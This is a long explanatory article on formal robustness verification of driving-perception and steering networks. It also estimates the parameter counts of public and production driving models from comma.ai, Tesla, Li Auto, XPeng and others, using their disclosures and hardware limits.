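That makes five proofs in 12 cases. In ten of the 12, the simulated drives match the verdict, meaning the car stayed in its lane if there was a proof and left it if there was none. The exceptions are fog and night for the arterial student trained in all conditions. It drove safely in both, but the property is false because the researchers found patterns of fog and of darkness, varying in strength from one position on the road to the next, that push the average past the limit. No single simulated drive contains such a pattern.

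The five proofs also don't establish that the car stays in its lane. The property measures only how much the steering changes from the network's own output in clear weather, and any error in that output adds to the change. In the simulated drives, the arterial student with a proof for low sun drifted by as much as 2.19 feet, the entire margin.

Averaging over the whole road can also hide a local error. The 133 positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so an error that lasts 1.85 seconds might show up at only one or two of them. Such an error could be several times the limit and barely change the average. Ghalan and colleagues tried a limit on the single worst position, but it rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average over a few neighbouring positions would be closer to what their own formula describes.

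### A driving rule over two networks

Verification can also cover several networks at once. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) checked a rule that involves two. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and accelerate exactly when it is not braking. One network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. The other takes the same image and outputs a decision to brake or accelerate. Each network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

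The images are real frames from ROAD-R, a collection of 22 dashcam videos from an autonomous vehicle. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds, kept 3,143 in which the vehicle's behaviour obeyed the rule, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. Each image has 320 × 240 colour pixels, or 230,400 values, all of which may vary.

The method turns the rule into arithmetic on the networks' outputs. The probability that the rule holds is

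P = (1 − P(car)) × (1 − P(red)) × P(accelerate) + P(brake)

For example, if the probabilities are 0.8 for a car, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, then P = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. The property requires P to stay above 0.5 for every image within the radius. The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the researchers could attach it to the two networks and give the combined network to an ordinary verifier.

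They used interval bounds without splitting, which took about 0.09 seconds per image. The middle column is based on the usual assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Radius ε | Share of one 8-bit brightness step | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.3% | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1.3% | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 2.6% | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 13% | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0% |

The proofs succeed only at radii well below one step of brightness, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Resizing an image in software can produce smaller changes, but nobody would notice them.

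The networks may be much more robust than these figures suggest, because interval bounds are loose. Manginas and colleagues propose tighter bounds and special training as remedies. They used interval bounds because complete verification is slow. In a separate test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the complete verifier Marabou took 314 seconds per image.

The rule also has a weakness that a larger radius would not fix. It constrains the networks' outputs without checking them against what is on the road. Suppose the light is red, but the detection network gives a red light a probability of 0.01 and the other network outputs a decision to accelerate. With no car in front, P is about 0.99, so the rule holds even though the car runs the light. Proving the rule therefore shows only that the two networks agree with each other. A proof that the car stops at red lights would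 also need the correct answer for each image, as the stricter form of local robustness does.

### Object detection

A detector has to place the box correctly as well as identify the class. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) measured box placement with intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of overlap. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The property to be verified is that the IoU stays at or above 0.5.

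The method first uses a standard verifier to compute a range for each edge of the predicted box. It must then find the lowest IoU these ranges allow. If the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and each predicted edge lies within 1 pixel of the true one, the overlap has an area between 64 and 100, and the predicted box has an area between 64 and 144. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest overlap with the largest box and gives 64 / (100 + 144 − 64), or about 0.36, which is too low to prove the property. But no predicted box can have both the smallest overlap and the largest area, because a 12 × 12 box would cover the true box completely.

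Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position. The IoU is therefore lowest when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. The lowest IoU among them is 0.64, for the 8 × 8 box inside the true one, so the property holds.

The researchers work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and their main example is a runway seen from a landing aircraft. Their network takes a 256 × 256 colour image and outputs four numbers, the coordinates of one box. It has about 16.9 million parameters, calculated from its list of layers, and nearly all of them are in one fully connected layer. In the hardest test, all 196,608 input values may vary independently. At a radius of 0.0004, about a tenth of a brightness step on the usual 0–255 scale, the exact IoU calculation raised the share of cases proved from 25%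 to 97.2%. At twice that radius, the share was only 27.8%.

The same network tolerated a larger change when a single number controlled the change. The share was 94.4% for a uniform brightness shift of up to 0.004, about one full step, and 66.7% for a shift of up to 0.008. Both shifts are too small to see. The tests used only one bound for the whole brightness range, so splitting the range into pieces, as Ghalan and colleagues did with fog, would probably give better results.

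In a landing system, another network would use the detected box to find the runway's corners. Using earlier results for such a network, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the pair could tolerate independent pixel changes of only 0.00000001 on every image, compared with 0.0002 for the detector alone. A car's perception system also passes results from one stage to the next, so a proof about its strongest stage may be little evidence that the whole system is robust.

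Cohen and colleagues' detector always outputs exactly one box. A road detector outputs many, then applies non-maximum suppression, which discards boxes that overlap a more confident one. They leave this step, and standard detectors such as YOLO, to future work. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, proposed a general way to state robustness properties for detectors. But according to *ROSAR* (2024), a study of detection in sonar images, formal analysis of full-size detectors such as YOLOX is infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. It presents adversarial attacks as a more efficient way to look for failures.

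The main advance since then is the competition's small YOLO detector, with its reduced backbone (the main part of the network).

The same benchmark probably supplies the largest perception network in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the latest version of a verification tool from Vanderbilt University. The paper calls the network TinyYOLO and describes it as a "perception-scale model". NNV3 checked three of the network's 72 properties, in 111 to 132 seconds each, and found that all three hold, but these results are probabilistic guarantees based on samples, not proofs. The properties' radius is 1/255, or one brightness step. If TinyYOLO is the competition's detector, α,β-CROWN's 66 deterministic proofs may cover changes of the same size. Their radius would then be considerably larger than that of the runway proofs, though on a much smaller image.

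### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so proving it fully robust means proving a separate classification property for each one. For a 1920 × 1080 image and 20 classes, the verifier would have to show that the correct class scores higher than the 19 others at each of about 2.1 million pixels, or about 39 million comparisons.

Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues extended NNV to this task in 2021, in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks using Relaxed Reachability*. NNV represents a set of images as a star set, which contains every image of the form

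x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is the original image, each v is a direction in which it may change, and a list of linear inequalities limits the numbers α. A convolution transforms c and the directions exactly. ReLUs are harder, and NNV's relaxed methods accept looser bounds there to save time.

Relaxing the approximate method saves time but can lose most of the proofs. In a test by Tumlin and colleagues on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the ordinary approximate method proved 10 of 20 instances in an average of 0.69 seconds. A relaxed version took 0.30 seconds and proved one.

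Star sets also need a lot of memory when many pixels may vary. If every value in a 1920 × 1080 colour image can change independently, the set has 6.2 million directions, each as large as the image. Storing them in full at four bytes per number would take about 155 terabytes. The largest image sets for which NNV3 has produced deterministic proofs are much smaller. For example, it proved seven of ten cases on four-frame videos of handwritten digits, in about 36 seconds each, at radii of up to three brightness steps.

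*Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) later applied the tool to a different kind of network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) used it for segmentation again, with probabilistic guarantees. Tumlin and colleagues write that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification", and they also use a probabilistic method for segmenting chest X-rays.

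### What the researchers simplified

Every one of these studies made the problem easier in some way, and most did so in several.

| Study | Parameters | Image size in pixels | Values that may vary | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* | About 250,000 in a standard PilotNet, before simplification | 200 × 200 grey for DroNet | All | Simpler replacement network |
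| Parameshwaran and Wang | About 11 million in a standard ResNet18, plus the decoder | 80 × 64 grey | 8 | Images from a decoder with few inputs; no colour |
| Ghalan and colleagues | About 10,000 and 89,000 for the highway students | 84 × 28 colour on the highway | 1 per position | Simpler student network; cropped, shrunken image; fixed speed |
| Manginas and colleagues | Not given | 320 × 240 colour | 230,400 | Tiny radius; a few probabilities instead of boxes |
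| Cohen and colleagues | About 16.9 million | 256 × 256 colour | 1 or 196,608 | Tiny changes; one box; no post-processing |
| Tumlin and colleagues, detector | Unknown | 52 × 52 colour, if it is the competition's network | 8,112 | Small backbone; no post-processing; probabilistic guarantee |

The two studies with the largest images have proofs only for changes too small to see. In the studies with visible changes, such as fog or motion blur, one or eight numbers determine the whole image. None of these studies combines a large image with a large set of independent changes, which is the combination that makes bounds loosest.

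The simplifications also differ in how much they weaken a guarantee. A carmaker could install a smaller network, and the proof would then apply to the network in the car. Cropping and shrinking the image is also acceptable if the car does the same, although distant objects may disappear. Using a decoder to generate the images weakens the guarantee more, because the car's images come from a camera. Leaving out non-maximum suppression weakens it too, because the car acts on the final list of boxes and the proof covers only the boxes before suppression.

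### Networks from production vehicles

None of these studies verified a network taken unchanged from a production vehicle. The steering networks in the studies by Parameshwaran and Wang and by Ghalan and colleagues were trained on simulated drives. DAVE-2 follows the design of PilotNet, a research system, and DroNet steers a drone. The runway detector is a small network that its developers call a toy model, and Manginas and colleagues trained the two networks behind the braking rule themselves.

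The closest case is a network Audi developed to compute an autonomous vehicle's next waypoint and heading. Researchers applied formal verification to the layers near its output, using an assume-guarantee argument, in which the conclusion holds only as long as a stated assumption does. Nothing indicates that this network ran in cars sold to customers.

These studies are only part of the literature, and a manufacturer could have verified a production network without publishing the result. Such a proof would have to overcome the limits on image size and perturbation radius that the published work has run into.

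## How large are the driving networks whose weights are public?

Companies that build driving networks have usually kept the weights secret, as KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes. The main exception on public roads is openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Its standard model has roughly 33 million parameters, and in 2026 comma.ai introduced a version with one billion. Other groups publish networks that take in far more camera data, but this does not show that those networks drive any vehicles.

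### What openpilot runs in a car

comma.ai sells a $999 device, the comma four, which the owner mounts behind the windscreen and connects to the car. It works with more than 350 models from 27 brands, and the company counts over 30,000 cars with one of its devices. openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning that it assists with steering and speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The network therefore runs in production cars, although the carmakers did not put it there.

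The openpilot driving model consists of two networks. The third-party *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* lists them as driving_vision.onnx and driving_policy.onnx (ONNX is a common file format for neural networks), running 20 times per second. According to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), the vision network uses FastViT, an image-network design that combines convolutions with parts of a transformer, to condense the camera images into a set of features. The policy network, a small transformer, takes the features from the last two seconds and outputs how sharply the car should turn and how hard it should accelerate or brake.

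The images come from two road-facing cameras, one narrow-view and one wide-view. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, from early 2026, the simulator that trains the policy uses images of 256 × 128 pixels in three colours for each view. The input in the car is probably similar, since the policy learned to drive from these images. At that size the two views together have 196,608 values, the same number as the runway detector's single image. One 1920 × 1080 colour frame has about 32 times as many.

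Such small images limit what the network can detect. On an earlier device, the narrow view covered 30 degrees. If 256 pixels span that angle, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away is about nine pixels wide. In a 60-degree wide view, it would be four or five.

The policy also uses features from the past two seconds, at five frames per second. A property that let every pixel vary across those ten time steps would have an effective input dimension of about two million. A property of a single time step would have to fix the earlier features at known values.

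Besides the action, the model predicts lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the path its own car will take. Most of these outputs do not affect the driving. The software displays the lane lines and road edges but does not steer by them. However, openpilot's standard cruise control uses the predicted position of the car ahead, along with radar, to slow down. Proving that small image changes do not move the predicted lane lines would therefore guarantee nothing about the steering, but a proof about the predicted car ahead could matter for braking.

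Goff and colleagues also limited how much information the vision network could pass to the policy network, to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in simulated images. During training they added noise to the vision network's features, so that these could carry only about 700 bits, the equivalent of 88 characters of plain text. Two images of the size above hold about 1.6 million bits. Because the limit applies to information in the presence of noise, the features can still be a long list of numbers that all vary, so verifying the policy network on its own is not necessarily a small problem.

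### Models used only for training

The largest networks by parameter count in comma.ai's publications never run in the car. They are part of a world model, which generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. The world model serves as a simulator for training the driving policy, which acts, receives the resulting image and learns from the outcome.

| Network | Parameters | Where it runs |
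|---|---|---|
| Driving model on the comma four | About 33 million | In the car |
| Driving model for an added graphics card | 1 billion | In the car |
| World models in the 2025 paper | 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion | Training only |
| World model for *openpilot 0.11* | 2 billion | Training only |
| Image compressor for that world model | 150 million | Training only |

The world model, which serves as the simulator, has 2 billion parameters, 60 times as many as the driving model on the comma four. comma.ai deliberately makes the driving model smaller because it expects a policy to exploit a simulator's flaws less if the policy is smaller than the simulator. Even the billion-parameter driving model is smaller than the world model.

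The figure of 33 million parameters is an estimate. comma.ai says its larger driving model has one billion parameters, 30 times as many as its latest model for the device alone. Both numbers are round. If "one billion" means 0.95 to 1.05 billion and "30 times" means 25 to 35 times, the smaller model has between 27 and 42 million parameters.

### Counting parameters from a file

A published model file offers an independent check, because nearly all of its bytes usually store weights:

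parameters ≈ file size in bytes / bytes per weight

A network's parameter count can be estimated from its file size, because each weight takes four bytes in 32-bit format, two in 16-bit and one in 8-bit. Qualcomm lists both figures for its *BEVDet*, a perception model that takes images from six cameras. The file is 171 MB and stores 32-bit numbers. Dividing 171 million by four gives 42.8 million parameters, or 44.8 million if a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes, as it does in some software. Both estimates are within about 3% of the 44 million that Qualcomm lists.

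Most large errors come from assuming the wrong number format. Assuming that the BEVDet weights are 16-bit, for example, would give 85.5 million parameters, nearly double the true count. The file name does not identify the format, since an ONNX file can hold any of these formats or a mixture. Compressed 8-bit models, for instance, often keep some values at higher precision.

Smaller errors arise because the file also contains a description of the network's layers and sometimes fixed tables that training never changed. Export software can merge layers, which removes some parameters without changing the output. Multiplying the dimensions of each stored array and adding up the results gives an exact count of the stored numbers, though separating learned weights from fixed tables still takes some judgement.

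The estimate of 33 million parameters for openpilot can be checked against the combined size of the model's two files, which should be about 67 MB in 16-bit format or 33 MB in 8-bit format. If the total is far from both, either the estimate is wrong or the files use another format.

### How the model changed

comma.ai began shipping models that learned to drive without reference to lane lines in 2021. A year later, *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) examined the model of that period, called Supercombo. This was a single network that predicted the car's path and other features of the road from one camera. The study attributed openpilot's success to this end-to-end design, in which one network does the work that other systems divide among separate modules.

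Hardware limited the growth of comma.ai's driving models. When the company enlarged its model and added the second camera view, each run still had to finish within 50 milliseconds and share the graphics processor with other programs, so its engineers first had to speed up the software that ran the network. According to the company, all of its driving models over ten years ran on about 10 watts.

Much of the later change was in training. *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, introduced a training method based on a world model but still produced the images with an older kind of simulator. That simulator shifted recorded pictures to show the road from a slightly different position, which worked only for small shifts. Version 0.11 generated the images with the world model as well, and comma.ai reports that the resulting policy became better at choosing a sensible speed on the highway.

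The jump in size came in 2026 with the billion-parameter model, which comma.ai announced for openpilot 0.11.2. That version was released on October 23, 2026. *openpilot 0.9.9* had added support for attaching a desktop graphics card in June 2025, but did not yet use one for driving. comma.ai now sells a $799 add-on called chestnut, which includes a card with 8 GB of memory that sits under a seat or in the passenger footwell.

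| Date | Driving model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supercombo, one camera | Less than 1 billion |
| 2025 | Version 0.10 | Less than 1 billion |
| 2026 | Latest model for the device alone | About 33 million |
| October 2026 | Model for chestnut | 1 billion |

According to comma.ai, the new model is bigger than all its predecessors combined. This sets the upper limit for the earlier models and also limits their average size. If there were 30 predecessors, for example, they could average at most 33 million parameters each.

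The chestnut model has 30 times the parameters but needs 100 times the arithmetic, so each weight is used in about three times as many operations on average. Larger images, or a finer division of the images, could explain this increase. Either would also increase the number of activations.

### How comma.ai tests it

comma.ai's published evidence for its driving model comes from tests, and one result matters for anyone choosing a property to verify. Goff and colleagues compared three policies. The first learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two practised in a simulator and learned from their own mistakes, one with shifted pictures and the other with a world model.

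| Test | Recordings only | Shifted pictures | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a good position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recorded drives did worst at actual driving. A steering mistake doesn't change the next image in a recording, but it does in a car, where small errors can add up until the images are unlike any the network was trained on. Local robustness doesn't account for this accumulation either, so a network whose output is stable around every recorded image could still steer the car out of its lane.

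A group of 500 openpilot users then tested the two simulator-trained policies for about two months, making 47,047 trips with one and 40,026 with the other. Openpilot was active for about half of the distance, which shows that people found it useful enough to leave on, but not that it was safe.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has since opened an investigation into comma.ai and openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles and that 11 other people were injured. Opening an investigation does not establish that the network caused the crashes. The regulator is looking into failures in an ordinary situation, a stopped car ahead, whereas most verification benchmarks use pixel-level disturbances.

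### Autoware, Apollo and other published models

Autoware is an open-source collection of driving software that includes many models. The Autoware Foundation publishes one of them, METEOR, which takes images from eight cameras at 768 × 432 pixels each. It processes the images from each moment without using earlier ones, and one of its outputs covers traffic lights. Its training data came from Japanese roads and some American ones. The foundation calls it a research artefact and states that it must not control a vehicle on public roads.

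A second model, Autoware's *tensorrt vad*, covers the whole task from images to a planned path. It uses six cameras at 640 × 384 pixels, and the published version is for the CARLA simulator. *Vision Pilot*, also from the Autoware project, is designed to use one forward camera for lane keeping and other assistance on highways. It runs on a chip that performs three to five trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its developers intend it for carmakers to install in series production, but that does not establish that it is in use on the road.

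| Model | Cameras | Pixels per image | Input values at one moment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot on the comma four | 2 | 256 × 128 in training | 0.2 million | Customers' cars |
| BEVDet | 6 | 704 × 256 | 3.2 million | Published for Qualcomm chips |
| Autoware's VAD model | 6 | 640 × 384 | 4.4 million | CARLA simulator |
| METEOR | 8 | 768 × 432 | 8.0 million | Research, not for public roads |

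METEOR takes in about 40 times as many values as openpilot. If both networks began with 64 filters at full resolution, a verifier would have to handle about 4 million activations in openpilot's first layer and about 170 million in METEOR's. Real networks often shrink the image in the first layer, which lowers both numbers, but the ratio would stay the same if both shrank it by the same factor.

BEVDet has a third more parameters than the estimate for openpilot but takes about 16 times as many input values, so the two are similar in size only by parameter count.

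Baidu also publishes driving software, called Apollo, and runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. The taxis may not use the public perception models, because a company can develop its commercial version separately. A model in the public repository therefore counts as a production driving network only if there is evidence that the taxis run it. Similarly, a vehicle that uses Autoware doesn't necessarily use every model published with it.

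### How typical these networks are

The standard openpilot model has about 33 million parameters, a quarter as many as VGG16, the image classifier in VNN-COMP. It is probably at the small end of current end-to-end driving networks, because it has to run on a device that draws about 10 watts, takes input from only two cameras, and has a driver who can correct it. A robotaxi without a driver has to handle far more by itself, and its operator can afford a bigger computer.

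A small network can still drive well by research standards. The open policy from KE:SAI has 68 million parameters, uses only cameras and trains in less than a day on eight data-centre GPUs. In the simulator AlpaSim, it outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Simulation is not real driving, but the result is a reason not to assume that every carmaker needs billions of parameters.

Published research models can also be too large to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes starting with larger models to produce ones that meet a vehicle's limits on computing and response time. A parameter count therefore indicates the size of a production model only if it is for the version in the vehicle.

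openpilot is moving beyond small networks with the chestnut add-on. comma.ai compares the computing power of a comma four fitted with it to that of Tesla's HW4 computer, and plans to focus mainly on models of this class. The 33-million-parameter network may soon be unrepresentative even of openpilot's own models.

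## What have carmakers and suppliers disclosed about their own networks?

Carmakers and their suppliers disclose much less than comma.ai does. They usually give the number of cameras and the speed of the chip, and sometimes the size of a network, but they don't publish the weights. According to news reports of an executive's remark, version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which reached its first customers in November 2026, has about ten billion parameters. Tesla itself has mostly given ratios rather than parameter counts.

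How reliable a disclosure is depends on its type. Engineers giving technical talks usually explain what they are counting, while executives on earnings calls often leave out which networks and which software version a figure covers. If a company gives no figure, the memory and speed of its chip put an upper limit on the network's size, but the network may be far smaller.

### Tesla's networks up to 2025

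Tesla gave its most detailed explanations of its networks at two public events called AI Day. In August 2021 its engineers described cars with eight cameras, each producing 1280 × 960 pixel images 36 times a second, and a network that merged the eight views before predicting what was around the car. The images were raw sensor data, with one value per pixel instead of three, so each set of eight images contained about 9.8 million values. A single image contained about 1.2 million, as many as are allowed to vary in the Collins Aerospace benchmark.

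At the second AI Day, in September 2022, Tesla's engineers said the networks running in the car had about one billion parameters in total. This is the best evidence on Tesla's network sizes because it is an absolute count from a technical talk, but it covers many networks with separate jobs. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page mentions 48 networks that together produce 1,000 different outputs. If the billion parameters were spread evenly over 48 networks, each would have about 21 million.

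Tesla has since moved to a single end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described this design at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. To show how much data such a network has to deal with, Elluswamy counted seven cameras with five megapixels each, 36 images a second and 30 seconds of history. Multiplying these gives

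7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 ≈ 38 billion pixels.

The camera input comes to about 1.5 billion patches of 5 × 5 pixels, and Elluswamy arrived at roughly two billion pieces of input after adding maps, motion data and sound. This is the data available to the network. The car is unlikely to process all of it afresh for every decision, since most of it was already there a moment earlier. But even a property that let every pixel vary at only a single moment would have an effective input dimension of about 35 million.

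### One tenfold increase or two

Since 2025, Tesla's executives have repeatedly announced a network ten times larger than the previous one, but it is unclear how many times this has happened.

In Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) for the second quarter, chief executive Elon Musk describes work to increase the parameter count by up to ten times on the computers already in the cars. Soon afterwards, the news site Teslarati quoted Musk as saying that a model in training had roughly ten times the parameters of the one in use. Tesla released version 14 that October, and Musk presented it as this larger model.

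In April 2026 Musk made a similar announcement about version 15. According to Teslarati, the new version would use a "large model" with about ten times as many parameters as the smaller one in most cars. TeslaMagz, another enthusiast site, reported at about the same time that the tenfold model would be version 15, not version 14.3. The two announcements may therefore refer to the same increase, delayed from version 14 to version 15.

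A ratio between two networks can be converted into sizes only if one network's parameter count is known. For Tesla, the only available count is second-hand. 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of version 15, attributes to Elluswamy an earlier statement that the network had grown from about one billion to about ten billion parameters. The report gives neither the date nor the occasion of that statement. Working backwards from it gives two possible histories of the network's size.

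| | Version 13 | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tenfold increases | About 100 million | About 1 billion | About 10 billion |
| One tenfold increase | About 1 billion | About 1 billion | About 10 billion |

The 2022 total of one billion parameters fits the second row better, because it would be odd for Tesla to shrink its networks to a tenth of their size and then enlarge them again. It is still possible, since the 2022 figure covered dozens of networks, and a single network that shares its early layers among all tasks can manage with fewer parameters. The size of version 13 remains uncertain by a factor of ten, but the two histories match on versions 14 and 15.

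Version 15 can show the driver a realistic moving picture of the car's surroundings, called Tesla Reality View. *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports Musk's explanation that an AI model with one billion parameters generates this picture. *盼了好久的FSD V15，真有25倍安全那么神吗？* (底盘研究组, 2026) instead attributes it to the same model that drives the car. Both could be right if the one billion parameters are an extra part attached to the driving network. It would then be unclear whether the ten-billion figure includes them, but a proof about the steering could ignore them either way.

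### What fits on Tesla's chips

The car's computer limits how large the network can be. According to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the first quarter, the current computer, called Hardware 4 or AI4, has 16 GB of memory for each of its two main chips, and the older Hardware 3 has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

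Ten billion parameters take up 20 GB in 16-bit format, 10 GB in 8-bit and 5 GB in 4-bit. The 16-bit version would not fit in the memory of one AI4 chip, so if the reported count is correct, Tesla either stores most of the weights in 8 bits or fewer, or divides the network between the two chips. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, so a proof about the 16-bit or 32-bit network that came out of training would not automatically hold for a compressed version in the car.

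Bandwidth is a separate limit. If the chip has to read every weight once for each new set of images, then

largest number of parameters ≈ bandwidth / (image rate × bytes per weight).

In 2019, Tesla's engineers gave the Hardware 3 chip's peak memory bandwidth as 68 GB per second. If the chip reads every weight once for each set of images, at 36 sets a second and one byte per weight, that allows about 1.9 billion parameters. Eight times the bandwidth allows about 15 billion. These limits are rough. They are higher if the network runs less often than the cameras or uses only some of its weights each time, and lower because the chip also has to read and write intermediate values. They are consistent with one billion parameters on the older computer and ten billion on the newer one, so the reported count is at least plausible.

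The driving network must also fit within the chip's computing power. 网通社's report cites Musk's statement that Reality View needs half of one of the chip's accelerators, and earlier leaked specifications that list three accelerators per chip. If both are correct, a model with one billion parameters uses a sixth of the chip's accelerator capacity. A driving network with ten times the parameters, run in the same way, would need more than one and a half chips. Generating video probably takes more computation per parameter than driving, but Tesla seems unlikely to have much computing power to spare.

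Musk expects an improved version of AI4 with 32 GB per chip to enter production around the middle of 2027. A ten-billion-parameter network in 16-bit format would then fit in memory. But he mentions only a 10% increase in computing power, so the new version would not support another tenfold increase in parameters.

### Which Tesla version is in which car

Tesla runs different networks in different cars. On the first-quarter 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja announced a distilled form of version 14 for Hardware 3. This is a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one, like the student networks in the study by Ghalan and colleagues. In November, 底盘研究组 reported that version 15 runs only on cars with Hardware 4 and that older cars remain on the distilled network, called v14 Lite.

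Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, says customers first received version 15 on November 21, 2026, with a wider release planned for December. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, describes the first recipients as early-access users. Most of the roughly 1.3 million customers Tesla counted as paying for FSD in the spring were therefore still using an earlier network.

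The robotaxis received an early form of version 15 first. According to Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026), a translated transcript of Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy described seven planned areas of improvement, and the robotaxi software already included 40% of the improvements. The robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities. It is unclear whether their software included the larger network of ten billion parameters, so these miles cannot be attributed to it.

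These quick changes make the network hard to verify, because a proof applies to only one set of weights. Musk called version 14.3 a "major architectural update" in the spring of 2026 and announced a complete overhaul for version 15, which arrived before the end of the year. A proof that took twelve months would have covered a network Tesla had already replaced. The images change as well. Musk says owners who move from Hardware 3 to Hardware 4 need new cameras along with the new computer.

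Tesla reports safety improvements, like parameter counts, as ratios without a baseline. It says that version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but Faisal notes that it has not published the underlying rate. Faisal also cites an estimate from the news site Electrek of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for version 15, which would imply about 2,000 miles for its predecessor.

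### Large models in the data centre and smaller ones in the car

Other companies have quoted larger numbers than Tesla, but the largest are usually for a model that stays in the data centre. The company distils a smaller network from that model to run in the car.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, announced a driving model with 72 billion parameters in April 2025. It planned to run that model in the cloud and distil smaller ones for its vehicles. In November 2025 it said the in-car version of its second-generation system had billions of parameters, without giving an exact count, compared with what it considered an industry norm of tens of millions. The system was for cars with the company's own Turing chips, which together perform about 2,250 trillion operations per second.

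Li Auto has been more specific. In 2024 it began shipping a system with two networks, each on its own chip: an end-to-end driving network and a 2.2-billion-parameter vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. In May 2025 chief executive Li Xiang described the successor, a vision-language-action model, which combines image understanding, language and driving in one network. Li Auto distilled it from a 32-billion-parameter model to 3.2 billion parameters, or close to four billion with the part that produces the driving actions. It reached customers in the second half of 2025.

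The distilled model is a mixture of experts, so each input activates only some groups of its weights. This adds another kind of case split for a verifier, because a small change to the image could activate different groups.

Li Auto's cars also show that more camera pixels do not always come with a larger network. Its L9 has six 8-megapixel cameras and five 2-megapixel cameras, for a total of about 58 million pixels. That is more than the total for the seven cameras in Elluswamy's example, but Li Auto's network is less than half the reported size of Tesla's.

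NVIDIA, which supplies Mercedes-Benz among others, released a reasoning model for driving called Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. It has about ten billion parameters, as does Tesla's version 15, but NVIDIA offers it as a teacher model from which developers can make smaller models for the car. Its size is not evidence of the size of the network in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which has ten cameras and uses NVIDIA's driving software.

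Waymo, which operates robotaxis, publishes detailed information about its sensors. Its fifth-generation vehicles have 29 cameras and its sixth-generation ones have 13, alongside lidar and radar. In December 2025 the company described training large teacher models and distilling them into smaller ones that run on board, but it did not give the size of either. Waymo also published EMMA, a driving model built on Google's Gemini, in 2024, but as research, so its size would be weak evidence about what runs in the taxis.

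| Company | Data-centre model | Model in the car | Type of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2022 | Not applicable | About 1 billion, all networks together | Technical talk |
| Tesla, version 15 | Unknown | About 10 billion | Press report of an executive's remark |
| XPeng, 2025 | 72 billion | "Billions" | Company presentations |
| Li Auto, 2024 | Unknown | 2.2 billion, plus a driving network | Company presentation |
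| Li Auto, 2025 | 32 billion | 3.2 billion to about 4 billion | Chief executive's remark |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | 10 billion | Smaller | Product announcement |

The large parameter counts of world models are also easy to mistake for the sizes of driving networks. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve described in 2023, has about nine billion parameters. It generates driving videos for training and testing and, like comma.ai's world models, does not drive a car.

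### Cars with a single front camera

Most cars on the road have far simpler systems than these. A common arrangement is one camera behind the windscreen and a small chip beside it, which together handle emergency braking, lane keeping and sign recognition. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking and a speed-limit assistant in all new cars since July 2024, so these modules are now standard there.

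Mobileye, an Israeli supplier whose chips are in more than 200 million vehicles, makes large and small systems. Its SuperVision system uses eleven cameras and two EyeQ5 chips. Its EyeQ6 Lite chip, for front-camera modules, supports a single eight-megapixel camera with a 120-degree view. The chip performs about five trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of the computing power in XPeng's best-equipped cars.

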